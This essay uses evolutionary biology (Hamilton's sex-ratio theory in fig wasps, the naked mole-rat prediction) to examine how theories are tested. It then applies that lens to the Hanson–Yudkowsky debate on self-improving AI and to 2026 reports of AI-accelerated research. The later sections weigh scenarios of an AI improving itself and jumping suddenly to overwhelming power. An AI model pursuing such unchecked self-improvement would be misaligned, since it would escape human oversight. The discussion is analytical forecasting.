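Darwin's theory of natural selection had implications for many particular cases, although it had no formula. The animals of the Galápagos Islands resemble those of South America, while the animals of the Cape Verde Islands resemble those of Africa, although both groups of islands are volcanic and dry. If a creator had fitted each species to its surroundings, the two groups should have had similar animals. If species descend from earlier species, the animals of each group should resemble those of the nearest mainland, as they do. Much of *On the Origin of Species* consists of facts like these, which naturalists already knew in 1859.

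Darwin also made a famous advance prediction. In 1862 he examined a Madagascan orchid with nectar at the bottom of a tube almost a foot long, and concluded that some moth there must have a tongue long enough to reach it. Entomologists described the moth in 1903, but most biologists had accepted evolution decades earlier.

*Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* relies on Darwin to defend after-the-fact explanation, but his success supports that defence better for common descent than for natural selection. Biologists soon agreed that species share ancestors, which is what the island animals suggest. Many of them still doubted that natural selection was the main cause of change until the 1930s, after R. A. Fisher and others had combined it with genetics and begun to derive quantities from it. One of those quantities was the proportion of sons among an animal's young. According to *Pollinating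 fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022), Darwin had come close to explaining this proportion, but in 1874 he left the problem to the future.

### Why half the young are male

Most mammals and birds produce about as many sons as daughters, even in species where a few males father nearly all the young. A herd with one male for every ten females would grow faster, but Fisher explained in 1930 why selection does not produce such herds.

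Suppose a generation of 25 males and 75 females has 300 young. Each has one father and one mother, so the males average 12 young and the females average 4. A mother therefore gets three times as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter. If the tendency to bear sons is heritable, it spreads, and males become more common until the advantage disappears. When females are scarce, a heritable tendency to bear daughters spreads for the same reason.

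In general, if a fraction m of the population's young are male, a mother whose own young include a fraction x of sons can expect grandchildren in proportion to

x/m + (1 − x)/(1 − m)

When m is a half, this equals 2 for any x, so no mother can gain by changing her ratio. This holds even if most males never mate, because the few that do raise the average. Strictly, selection equalises the total effort that parents put into each sex. If a son took twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, the population would settle at two daughters for every son.

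The equal sex ratio is weak evidence for natural selection, because everyone already knew about it and it has another explanation. In mammals, half of the father's sperm carry an X chromosome and half carry a Y, which would produce equal numbers of sons and daughters even if selection had never acted on the ratio. Equal numbers are very likely under both explanations, so they hardly favour either. A better test needs animals for which Fisher's reasoning predicts a different ratio.

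### Sons who compete with their brothers

Hamilton (1967) found such animals by looking for an unstated assumption in Fisher's argument. The argument requires males to compete for mates across the whole population, which they don't do in many small insects. The wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs on the pupa of a fly. The young wasps mate beside the pupa as soon as they emerge, and then the daughters fly off to find new pupae while the sons stay behind. If one mother laid all the eggs, her sons compete only with each other for mates, so most of them add nothing to her number of grandchildren.

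Hamilton considered n mothers who lay equal numbers of eggs in one isolated patch. Their young mate at random there, each daughter mates once, and only the daughters leave. A mother's success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with. If a fraction x of every brood is male, there are (1 − x)/x females for each male. Now suppose one mother replaces a daughter with a son.

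- The new son gets an average share of the matings, (1 − x)/x. He takes them equally from all the males in the patch, and 1/n of those are his brothers, so his mother's net gain is (1 − 1/n) × (1 − x)/x.
- She loses the daughter, and she also loses the 1/n chance that one of her own sons would have mated with that daughter. Her loss is 1 + 1/n.

At the best ratio the gain equals the loss:

(1 − 1/n) × (1 − x)/x = 1 + 1/n

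Solving for x gives

x = (n − 1)/2n

The predicted proportion of sons is a quarter for two mothers and 45% for ten, and it approaches Fisher's half as the number of mothers grows. For a single mother it is zero, which Hamilton took to mean that she should have just enough sons to fertilise all her daughters.

The case of two mothers with 100 eggs each shows what kind of best this is.

| Her sons | Her neighbour's sons | Her daughters | Matings by her sons | Her total |
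|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 83 | 133 |
| 25 | 50 | 75 | 42 | 117 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A mother with 50 sons outscores a neighbour with 25, by 133 to 117, but she would have scored 150 if she had also laid 25. When mothers are paired at random, those with 25 sons therefore leave more descendants on average than those with 50, however common each type is. If both mothers had only one son, each would score 198, and someone who believes in adaptation for the good of the group would expect that outcome. That outcome can't last, because a mother who laid 25 sons beside a neighbour with one would score 242 to the neighbour's 106.

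Hamilton's theory therefore predicts a different sex ratio from its rivals. For two mothers, his argument implies that a quarter of the offspring will be sons, while selection for the good of the group implies almost none and random sex determination by sperm implies half. His formula has no free parameter, since biologists can count n, the number of mothers.

Hamilton also noticed that the formula was slightly wrong for wasps, whose males hatch from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of genes. When he simulated this kind of inheritance for two mothers, the best proportion of sons was between 0.205 and 0.215, and he could not explain why it differed from the formula's value of 0.25. The cause was inbreeding, which makes a wasp more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons. In *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, Taylor and Bulmer (1980) derived the formula for both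 ordinary and wasp inheritance. For wasps, it has an extra factor of (4n − 2)/(4n − 1), which changes the answer for two mothers to 3/14, or 0.214, within the range Hamilton found. They derived this correction from wasp genetics and did not fit it to counts of sons.

### What Hamilton knew in 1967

When Hamilton published his theory, he included a list of 26 insects and mites, from 16 families, in which brothers usually mate with sisters and males are scarce. In one of them, the mite *Acarophenax tribolii*, the males usually mate with their sisters and die inside their mother, before they are born. Facts like these could easily have suggested the theory, so it is safer to treat them as accommodation.

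Hamilton's comparison of bark beetles is stronger evidence because it separates his theory from its main rival. In *Poecilips gedeanus*, the young mate before they leave the tree where they grew up, and an entomologist working in Malaya found only 21 males among 196 beetles. In *Carposinus perakensis*, beetles leave before pairing off, and 26 of 58 were male. In a third group, beetles also leave first, but each successful male attracts several females. Males make up about half of this group, and many die without mating. They should be scarce if, as the rival theory holds, scarce males are an adaptation that helps polygamous populations grow. Hamilton could not explain *Dendroctonus monticolae*, in which about a third of the beetles were male although fewer than 1% of the females had mated before leaving.

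The only quantitative experiment came from H. G. Wylie, who reported in 1966 that 20% of the eggs *Nasonia* females laid were male under ordinary conditions. When he crowded the females together on pupae that other wasps had already used, the figure rose to 59%. The formula never predicts more than 50%. Hamilton pointed out that Wylie's wasps were not fresh from the wild and that his own model left out several features of their lives. He claimed only that the change was in the direction the model predicted.

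### Counting sons in wasps and figs

The tests that followed used facts that nobody had when Hamilton wrote. In one of them a wasp finds a pupa on which another has already laid. Hamilton had worked out the second wasp's best reply for broods of equal size, and in 1980 John Werren extended the reasoning to unequal ones. If the first wasp left e eggs, of which s are male, and the second lays f eggs, Hamilton's way of counting success gives the second wasp's best number of sons as

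√(s × (e + f)/2) − s

or all f of her eggs, if that is fewer. Suppose the first brood has 40 eggs, including 4 sons.

| Eggs the second wasp lays | Her best number of sons | As a share of her brood |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 40 | 9 | 22% |
| 80 | 11 | 14% |

*Parasitoid Sex Ratios*, from the University of Maryland, explains that a very small second brood on a host should be all sons, because the first wasp has left many daughters for them to mate with and few rivals. Werren let *Nasonia* females lay on pupae that already carried a brood, and used an inherited marker to tell the two broods apart. Second wasps with relatively small broods laid mostly sons, and the proportion of sons was lower in larger broods, roughly as the theory implied. A general bias towards daughters among inbred wasps would not have produced this pattern. Werren also had little room to adjust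 the predicted curve, because it was calculated from the sizes of the two broods and the number of sons in the first.

In 1985 Edward Allen Herre published a similar test on the wasps that pollinate figs. A female enters a fig through an opening so tight that she often loses her wings. She lays her eggs in the flowers inside and usually dies there. Her offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters leave. A biologist who opens the fig just before the daughters leave can count the dead mothers and their sons and daughters, since the two sexes look very different.

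Herre also allowed for how inbred each species is. Where most figs have one mother, most wasps are the children of brothers and sisters. His formula, in the form that Greeff and Kjellberg give, is

best proportion of sons = (n − 1)/2n × (4h − 2)/(4h − 1)

where n is the number of mothers in the fig at hand and h is the average number per fig in the species. (The average is the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to figs with few mothers.) If h is 1.16, two mothers in a fig should have 18% sons. If h is 3.25, they should have 23%. The theory therefore implies a difference between species in figs with the same number of mothers, and a biologist can calculate it by counting corpses, without first looking at any sex ratios. Herre found that the proportion of sons rose with the number of mothers, and that the more inbred species had fewer sons.

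Biologists have since repeated such counts on many species. Greeff and Kjellberg gathered 36 sets of data on 25 species of fig wasp. Of the 33 that included figs with two mothers, only 2 showed a lower proportion of sons in those figs than in figs with one mother. If rises and falls were equally likely and the data sets were independent, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about one in 15 million. Some of the data sets come from the same species and many from close relatives, so the true probability is higher, but luck is still a poor explanation.

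The theory predicts the direction of the change in sex ratio better than the exact proportions. The proportion of sons was on average 1.5 percentage points below the formula's prediction in broods from two mothers, and 4.3 points below in broods from three. In 17 of the 20 species with data on three mothers, the proportion was lower than predicted. Single mothers had about 12% sons, more than a model by C. J. Nagelkerke implies they need. Hamilton's own fig wasp data fitted his theory worse than almost anyone else's.

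A simpler habit could also produce much of the pattern. Fig wasps tend to lay most of their sons before their daughters. When two mothers share a fig, each may run out of room before she has finished, so she lays fewer daughters and the proportion of sons rises, even if she ignores her companion. Lack of room can't explain everything, because in 13 species mothers who shared a fig laid more sons each. In two species, experimenters put a mother in a fig with a companion who could not leave offspring because they had cut off her egg-laying organ or irradiated her. The mother still had more sons than she would have had alone. Selection may well have shaped the simpler habit too, but the higher proportion of sons is weaker evidence of fine adjustment than it first appeared.

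The theory itself implies that sex ratios should match its predictions only loosely in some cases. Greeff and Kjellberg calculated that when everyone else has equal numbers of sons and daughters, a mother alone in her fig gains 80% by having 10% sons. Once the whole population has a suitable bias, a mother gains much less by finely adjusting her sex ratio to the number of mothers in her fig. In a fig where two mothers lay 210 eggs each and the best number of sons is 45, a mother who has between 42 and 48 sons loses no more than a thousandth of her success. Selection could remove errors this small from a large population if conditions stayed the same for long enough, but the broods of the other mothers keep changing the best number of sons.

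Greeff and Kjellberg discuss eleven possible reasons for the surplus of daughters. With so many, a defender of the theory could explain away almost any prediction error of this size, so each reason needs its own evidence, which some have. Genetic tests showed that certain figs contain two species of wasp that biologists had counted as one, and separating the broods improved the theory's fit. Other explanations did badly. The bacterium *Wolbachia* biases many insects towards daughters, but infected and uninfected fig wasps have similar sex ratios. Early deaths might explain the shortage of sons in one species, where 23% of male larvae died compared with 4% of females, but in another species more of the females died.

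Steven Orzack, a biologist who has long been sceptical of the claimed fit, raised the more basic difficulty that the theory concerns what each mother does, while most studies report averages. If half the mothers in a population had 5% sons and the other half had 38%, the average would be close to 3/14 although no mother was near it. For *The Comparative Biology of Genetic Variation for Conditional Sex Ratio Behavior* (1991), Orzack, Parker and Gladstone bred 12 strains of *Nasonia*, each from one wild female, and tracked individual wasps in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The strains' sex ratios differed significantly at every group size. In an earlier study of strains from a wild population, *Genetic variation for sex ratio traits within a natural population* (1990), Orzack and Parker estimated that the strains' average success differed by about 10% because of their sex ratios. If selection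 had brought every wasp to the best ratio, these inherited differences should have disappeared.

### A mammal with a queen

Theories that make no numerical predictions can also make risky claims if they are specific enough. Ants, termites and some bees live in colonies where a queen breeds and sterile workers help her, which biologists call eusociality. In the early 1970s, biologists knew of no eusocial mammals or birds. The zoologist Richard Alexander argued in 1974 that the most important factor in the evolution of eusociality was the chance for parents to turn their offspring into helpers. Gadagkar (2021), in *More Fun Than Fun*, reports that Alexander also thought a protected nest made this much easier. Critics replied that birds and mammals are devoted parents too, so some of them should have evolved queens and workers.

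Alexander responded by working out what such an animal would be like, according to the National Center for Science Education's *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* (1997). He started from termites, whose nests inside logs are safe, can grow with the colony and are close to plenty of food. No log is big enough for a large colony of vertebrates, so the animal would have to live underground, and would probably be a rodent. It would eat large roots and tubers, because small scattered roots favour animals that forage alone. Such tubers grow where wet and dry seasons alternate. The soil would have to be hard clay, to keep out predators that dig. The main predator would be something like a snake, which could enter the burrow but be stopped by one or two defenders. These conditions pointed to the open woodland or scrub of Africa.

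He described the animal in lectures at seven American universities in 1975 and 1976. At one of them, in Flagstaff, Arizona, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him that he had perfectly described the naked mole-rat of East Africa. Jennifer Jarvis had studied the animal's ecology and physiology, but nobody yet knew how its colonies worked. In 1981 she reported that they have a breeding queen and workers. In *Morphological castes in a vertebrate* (2000), O'Riain, Jarvis and colleagues found that the bodies of breeders and helpers also differ, because the bones of a female's lower back lengthen after she begins to breed.

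Naked mole-rats had lived this way long before Alexander gave his lectures, but no biologist knew it, so he could not have built his theory around it. This makes the case an advance prediction about something old, like the bog fossils of the island beetles. The twelve features in his description are weaker evidence than twelve independent successes would be, because many of them follow from one another. He described what a eusocial vertebrate would be like if one existed, and could have kept his theory if nobody had ever found one. The claim became risky only when Vaughan named a species, because most burrowing rodents have no queen. We also hear of this hypothetical animal because it turned out to be real, and nobody has kept a list of hypothetical animals that were never found.

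### Stories that fit anything

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused other biologists of inventing a use for every trait they studied. Their example came from St Mark's in Venice, where mosaics fill the tapering triangular spaces beneath the dome. The spaces are there because the dome rests on arches, but the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect made the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists accepted an adaptive story because it was plausible, and replaced it with another when it failed. Critics now call these accounts "just-so stories", after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. The accounts have the same weakness as the reasoning of the witch-trial judges, who could explain any behaviour as a sign of guilt.

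Equal numbers of sons and daughters in mammals could be a by-product of how males make sperm. The sex ratios of wasps are harder to dismiss as evidence, because they could have contradicted the theory. A review of *Adaptationism and Optimality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a proposal by David Baum and Michael Donoghue to judge an adaptive hypothesis by its likelihood ratio against the hypothesis that the trait evolved without selection for its supposed role.

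Suppose two mothers in a fig have 100 young, 20 of them male. If each egg's sex is independent of the others, this brood favours Hamilton's corrected figure of 3/14 over a sperm lottery, in which each egg is equally likely to be male or female, by about 200 million to 1. It favours Hamilton's figure by only about 9 to 1 over a vaguer rival, on which every number of sons from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Real broods vary more than coin tosses do, so the evidence from one brood is weaker than this. Counting more broods of the same species soon stops helping, because they may all share some peculiarity, so the case against the vague rival has to come from testing other species.

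Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in 1990 that critics misunderstood what models like Hamilton's are for. Such a model combines the general idea that selection favours the best available option with specific assumptions about what the options are and how to measure success. They argued that a test bears on the specific assumptions. When fig wasps have more daughters than the model predicts, biologists ask whether the mothers arrived together or laid equal broods, rather than whether natural selection exists. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, observe that defenders of such models deny assuming that traits are optimal but admit assuming that those traits have adaptive explanations.

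This is a fair account of how biologists work, but if no result could count against selection, no result can support it either. Sex ratios are evidence for selection only where the specific assumptions have independent support. A biologist who has watched fig wasps mate inside the fig and counted the dead mothers has fewer assumptions to blame if the calculated sex ratio is wrong, so a correct one is stronger evidence for selection.

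Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a more direct test of selection. They distinguished three claims about a trait's evolution: that selection played some part, that it was an important cause, and that it was enough on its own. To test the last claim, a biologist builds a model containing only selection and checks whether it predicts the right numbers for individuals as well as on average. If such models succeed for most traits, selection alone is usually a sufficient explanation. By this standard the wasps provide good evidence that selection was important, but the inherited differences between *Nasonia* strains are evidence that it was not sufficient. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, argues that biologists seldom mean to claim that selection was the only important influence, and that they often use such a model just to represent the part selection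 played.

Their proposal also requires a fair sample of traits, and sex ratios are not one. Biologists chose to study them partly because the theory gives an exact answer for them and a mother's success is unusually easy to count. The wasp results show that selection can bring a trait close to a calculated best value, but not how often it does so for traits such as beak shape or brain size, where nobody has a formula as simple as Hamilton's.

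## The speeding-up of evolution and history: Hanson's test of Yudkowsky's theory

Hamilton's formula concerns what natural selection produces, while Yudkowsky's theory also concerns how fast a search produces things and why that speed has changed so much. Life existed for about three billion years before the first animals, yet humans went from farms to factories in about ten thousand years. Yudkowsky offered an explanation in 2008 on the blog he shared with Hanson. Hanson, who relied mainly on research into economic growth, worked out what the explanation implied about the past, checked those implications and concluded that the explanation was mostly wrong. Yudkowsky replied that his theory didn't imply those things. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange with the comments they left under each other's posts.

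### When a search changes the searcher

Yudkowsky separates the process that searches, which he calls the meta level, from the things it finds, which he calls the object level. Before humans, the searching process was natural selection. The things it found, such as cats and butterflies, are far more complicated than selection itself, but a better cat doesn't change how selection works. Cats learn, but their knowledge disappears when they die, so cat brains add little to any cumulative search.

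A few changes did reach the meta level. Sex let selection recombine genes from different parents, and cells and DNA also changed how selection worked. Human brains then began a second, much faster search. Selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Writing and science later improved how people think but left the brain as it was when farming began. Yudkowsky wrote that after each such change "everything proceeds faster from there".

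An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no part of its searching process out of reach. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. Normally the labourer's speed is constant, but suppose it were proportional to the distance already covered:

constant speed: distance = c × t

speed proportional to distance: distance = d × e^(rt)

Here t is time, c is the constant speed, d is the starting distance and r is the speed gained for each metre covered. At a steady metre a minute, the first labourer covers 60 metres in an hour. If the second starts one metre along and his speed in metres per minute is always a tenth of his distance in metres, he begins at a tenth of the first labourer's speed but is 403 metres along after an hour.

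Whether an AI takes off in this way depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible, which Yudkowsky calls k. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to about ten in all and the process dies out. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings over a hundred improvements. He therefore expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to explode, with only a narrow range of k producing a gradual rise.

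Hanson had already observed that long periods of steady growth in the past were separated by rare jumps to a faster rate, and he expected another jump, after which the world economy would double every week to month. Yudkowsky objected that the size of the jump should depend on what caused it. If the next great invention was a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he thought the economy might double about every seven years, because the brain would still work in much the same way. He thought a self-improving AI that ran millions of times faster than human thought could produce much faster growth than Hanson forecast.

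### Three levels of innovation and the fossil record

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was using an untested theory of his own where economists had ideas with a long record of use. To test the theory, he read it as ranking innovations by how much they should speed up growth:

1. a new kind of optimiser, which means natural selection, human brains with culture, or an AI as general as a human mind
2. an improvement to an existing optimiser, such as cells, sex, writing or science
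3. an ordinary discovery that makes other discoveries easier

The arrival of natural selection and of human culture should then have brought the largest jumps in growth. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought much smaller ones, and everything else smaller ones still.

He compared this with five dramatic events in the fossil record. The last column below gives the classification that Yudkowsky offered five months later.

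| Event | Billions of years ago | Yudkowsky's classification |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Mainly opened up new designs; whether they also changed the searching process is "a matter of taste" |
| Simple cells growing in threads | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single cells of the more complex kind found in plants and animals | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sexual reproduction among such cells | 1.1 | The clearest case of a change to the searching process |
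| Animals with many cells | 0.6 | Opened up a huge range of designs but did not change the searching process |

Hanson counted perhaps two of the five as improvements to an optimiser and none as a new optimiser. The beginning of human culture, which belongs in the top rank, is far less noticeable in the record than any of them. He acknowledged that fossils are too patchy to expect a close match, and concluded only that they did not strongly support the ranking.

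Hanson thought more recent history gave a clearer test. The last three great transitions were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and by his estimates the jumps in growth rate were of similar size. The theory as he read it implies that the jump with the arrival of humans should have been much larger than the other two.

Hanson also thought the theory was wrong about the causes. He said that writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but that few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers. He thought it more plausible that people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Farming began thousands of years before writing, so the two were further apart in time than he allowed. He also argued that scientific ways of thinking had appeared in many times and places before industry, without much effect. He guessed that industry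 grew out of networks of specialists, which could form only when the economy was large and dense enough.

Hanson drew the lesson that an AI may be able to rewrite itself without having the wisdom to do so usefully, so gaining the ability might not cause a dramatic jump. In a later post he gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart intended his team to use its computer tools to build better tools, and then to repeat the process with those. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. In Hanson's view, tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, which a few brilliant people cannot supply.

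A later online discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, includes a summary of Hanson's post that agrees with his verdict and describes the theory's predictions as apparently false.

### Better wolves, and fewer of them

Yudkowsky was surprised that Hanson had tried to derive predictions about growth. He praised the attempt but thought that population was a poor measure of how fast a search is going. He imagined a new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but uses 10% more energy. It drives out the old kind, but if the supply of rabbits stays the same, a forest that fed 1,000 of the old wolves can feed only about 909 of the new, so the population falls even though selection has found a better design. Better weapons could similarly reduce the number of humans.

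Yudkowsky had no better measure for the fossils. The biologist George Williams had argued in 1966 that nobody could say what "progress" in evolution was. A liver fluke, a parasite of sheep and snails, has a far more complicated life cycle than a frog. Lampreys and other fish with ancient body plans compete so well that fishery biologists fear them. Yudkowsky would have preferred to measure how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change. He expected sex to speed this up. But he couldn't tell whether sex should have produced more new species or fewer, because it both speeds up selection and mixes a population's genes.

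His theory also had many free parameters. He divided the speed of a search into three parts: how many good designs lie near the current one, how many resources go into searching, and how much searching those resources buy. Each could vary from case to case. He could only guess how population size would affect the speed of evolution in wolves, suggesting that in some conditions the speed would rise with the logarithm of the population.

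That guess matters a great deal for farming. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of farming when he listed the major innovations. Once Hanson raised it, he suggested that farming had helped by supporting a hundred times as many people, and eventually cities and specialists. Suppose the population rose from 5 million to 500 million. The speed of human discovery would have risen a hundredfold if it is proportional to population, but by only 30% if it is proportional to the logarithm of population. Yudkowsky's theory allowed both, so nobody could have used it to calculate how large the jump from farming should be.

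Yudkowsky also disowned the ranking that Hanson had taken from his post. He now said that ordinary discoveries could have small, medium or huge effects, depending on how many new designs they brought within reach, and that changes to the searching process were rare. They are rare partly because selection has no foresight, so it can't favour a change because it will speed up evolution a thousand generations later.

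Yudkowsky said he wanted first to understand what was going on, and only then to see whether he could manage some "non-obvious retrodictions". He thought his theory could support loose claims such as "things should speed up here", but not a claim that growth would become twice as fast. He called this kind of reasoning the weak inside view. It starts from causes, as a calculation of a rocket's path does, but lacks the exact laws. He thought it was the best anyone could do for an unprecedented event, since past cases would be too different to give a reliable average.

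Hanson was not satisfied. He asked why a change to the searching process should cause a speed-up in the future if the great speed-ups of the past had no particular connection with such changes. He hoped that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, there were some other data to connect them to.

### A theory that failed, or one that was never at risk

Hanson's test depends on three claims. A change to the searching process makes the search faster, a faster search finds better designs sooner, and better designs lead to larger populations or more striking fossils. The wolves show that the third claim can be false, so the record doesn't refute the first. Biologists testing the sex ratio models could watch the wasps to check their assumptions, but nobody can measure how fast genes replaced one another before and after the first sexual cells appeared.

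Yudkowsky's defence protects his theory from Hanson's test, but it also means that the test could not have supported the theory. Suppose that the theory as Hanson read it gave an 80% chance that the jump at the arrival of humans was clearly the largest of the last three. On a rival theory, in which the kind of innovation makes no difference, the chance might be one in three. The jump was not clearly the largest, which had a 20% chance on the first theory and a 67% chance on the rival, so the result favours the rival by about 3 to 1. In the version Yudkowsky gave in November, an innovation of any kind may have an effect of any size. That version gives either result about the same chance as the rival does, so neither result would favour one over the other.

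Yudkowsky had written in June that everything goes faster after a change to the searching process, and that such changes mark off the epochs of life on Earth. Hanson quoted both remarks. Though vague, they are claims about the past, so it was fair to test them. It seems that the June theory fit the recent record poorly and that the record could not contradict anything in the November theory.

A reader in the later online discussion suggested a way to save more of the original idea. A change to the search process affects the speed of improvement, or even the rate at which that speed increases, so its effects should take longer to show. Suppose one invention adds 10 units of improvement every century, while another raises the speed of improvement by 1 unit per century every century. The second would take twenty centuries to match the first in total improvement. Writing could therefore have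 mattered enormously without causing a visible jump when it appeared. The argument is mathematically good, but it makes the theory even harder to test unless someone can calculate the delay. Otherwise, a defender could attribute the Industrial Revolution, or whatever comes next, to writing.

The fossil events are better evidence for Yudkowsky's theory than Hanson recognised. Changes to the search process are extremely rare compared with ordinary adaptations. If only one innovation in a thousand were of this kind, and such innovations had no more effect than others, the chance of finding two or more among the five most dramatic events would be about one in 100,000. Hanson granted that they may well have larger effects on average. But Yudkowsky had no definition that would let someone else identify these changes before knowing which ones turned out to matter. He treated the status of cells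 as a matter of taste, and when he came to DNA, he remarked that his categories were already breaking down. Biologists may also remember the origin of sex as a great event because it changed how evolution works, in which case its place on the list isn't independent evidence.

Yudkowsky's best answer to Hanson's question about the future doesn't depend on this history. Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, came from human engineers thinking at human speed. Yudkowsky argued that if minds at least as well designed thought a million times faster, progress in chips should speed up, however regular the old trend had been. Most people would accept this from what they know about engineers. The argument supports a claim about the direction of the change in pace, and he was right that such a claim can deserve confidence without a formula.

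It doesn't support his claim that self-improvement would probably fizzle or explode. Whether it would do either depends on k and on how k changes as the easy improvements run out. If k began at 3 and fell towards 1, growth would be fast at first and then level off. Yudkowsky thought that anyone predicting a smooth rise had to invent diminishing returns of just the right strength. But the claim that only a narrow range of values gives a gradual rise is quantitative, and he had said that his theory was too loose to supply quantities. He also argued that selection had acted on human ancestors at a roughly constant strength, and had not needed exponentially more time for each further step in intelligence. This is a real retrodiction, though what it shows depends on how human intelligence evolved.

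### Which ideas have a track record

Much of the rest of the argument was about which concepts to use when reasoning about an event without precedent. Hanson recommended testing ideas on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. If an astronomer proposes a new kind of matter to explain the vast empty regions of the universe, she should look for some of it nearby before trusting the explanation. He thought it was far too easy to invent a concept that makes sense of a remote case and nothing else. Ideas about economic growth had the advantage that thousands of researchers had spent decades applying them to real economies.

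Yudkowsky doubted that those applications were relevant. He compared two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. We can note that other people who drank it died, or work out from chemistry that the poison will block the signals from his nerves to his muscles. The second method works even if nobody has drunk hemlock before, provided that its parts are familiar. He complained that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together as sudden speed-ups nearly assumes the conclusion that the next one will resemble the others.

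This is a fair criticism of Hanson's own forecast. Economists have tested their theories mostly on modern societies in which human brains did the thinking. The claim that one jump in growth resembles the next relies on three or four jumps, and Hanson put the chance that the series would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half. He said a failure would surprise him by only one or two bits, which is like seeing a coin land heads once, or twice in a row. Hanson's forecast was riskier than Yudkowsky's because it included a number, but he had little confidence in it himself.

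The hemlock example has a weakness too. Chemists can predict the effect of a new poison because they have tested their theory of molecules on many others, but Yudkowsky's concepts of search speed and search efficiency had no comparable record. Laboratory tests could have helped to build one. Yudkowsky mentioned that a biologist might check whether larger populations evolve faster in the way he guessed. If the speed of adaptation grows with the logarithm of population size, raising a population from a thousand to ten thousand should make adaptation a third faster, whereas if speed is proportional to population size, it should make adaptation ten times as fast. This would be the kind of test on a familiar case that Hanson wanted, and it could distinguish between two versions of the theory that fossils can't.

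Yudkowsky asked Hanson which ideas, tested before humans existed, would have let anyone foresee humans. Hanson admitted that imaginary observers of the time might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. His rule can therefore fail at the kind of event they were arguing about. Yudkowsky had conceded much the same about his own approach when he wrote that he might have expected the first self-copying molecule to fill its tidal pool and stop there. Neither claimed to have a method that would have worked on the earlier occasions.

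### What Yudkowsky ruled out in 2008

Two weeks after defending his theory's lack of retrodictions, Yudkowsky listed some things that should not happen in the future. A self-improving AI should not climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. If an AI does little to modify itself, programmers should not be able to push it smoothly past that level without it coming to understand its own workings and taking off. He thought it possible but unlikely that programmers would push such an AI only as far as average human ability, and this would count against him "to some degree". He also did not expect the future he understood Hanson to predict, in which a varied economy of specialised AIs improved rapidly as a whole while no single AI could do everything a human can.

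Yudkowsky made these predictions in advance, and the evidence so far partly contradicts one of them. In his 2021 discussion with Ngo, he acknowledged that AI had made large gains from scaling (training larger models with more data and computing power) before any system improved itself recursively. Human researchers produced those gains. This resembles the course he had called unlikely, although it doesn't settle what happens at higher levels of ability.

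Hanson's expectations have not done well either. In 2008 he thought that engineers would probably copy a human brain into a computer before they built an AI directly, and that copying a brain would take about two to six decades. Nobody has copied a human brain, but companies now sell directly built systems that write software and carry out research tasks. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI able to do a scientist's work would also need to be able to learn many other jobs, and the leading systems are general. The two men's largest disagreement, which remains open, was about whether one AI would go suddenly from near powerlessness to overwhelming power. Hanson gave this less than a 1% chance, and Yudkowsky seemed to give it more than 10%.

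### AI that helps to build AI

By 2026 AI companies were using their models to develop the next ones, so there was beginning to be some evidence about the claim that things should speed up. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

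The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that the company's scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that would be about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, if the earlier rate is 1.

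The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that the acceleration is clear only if one counts models that Anthropic has not released. Outsiders cannot easily check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removal by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others to go faster. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was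 about to sell shares to the public, while the idea of an intelligence explosion was helping to drive the AI boom.

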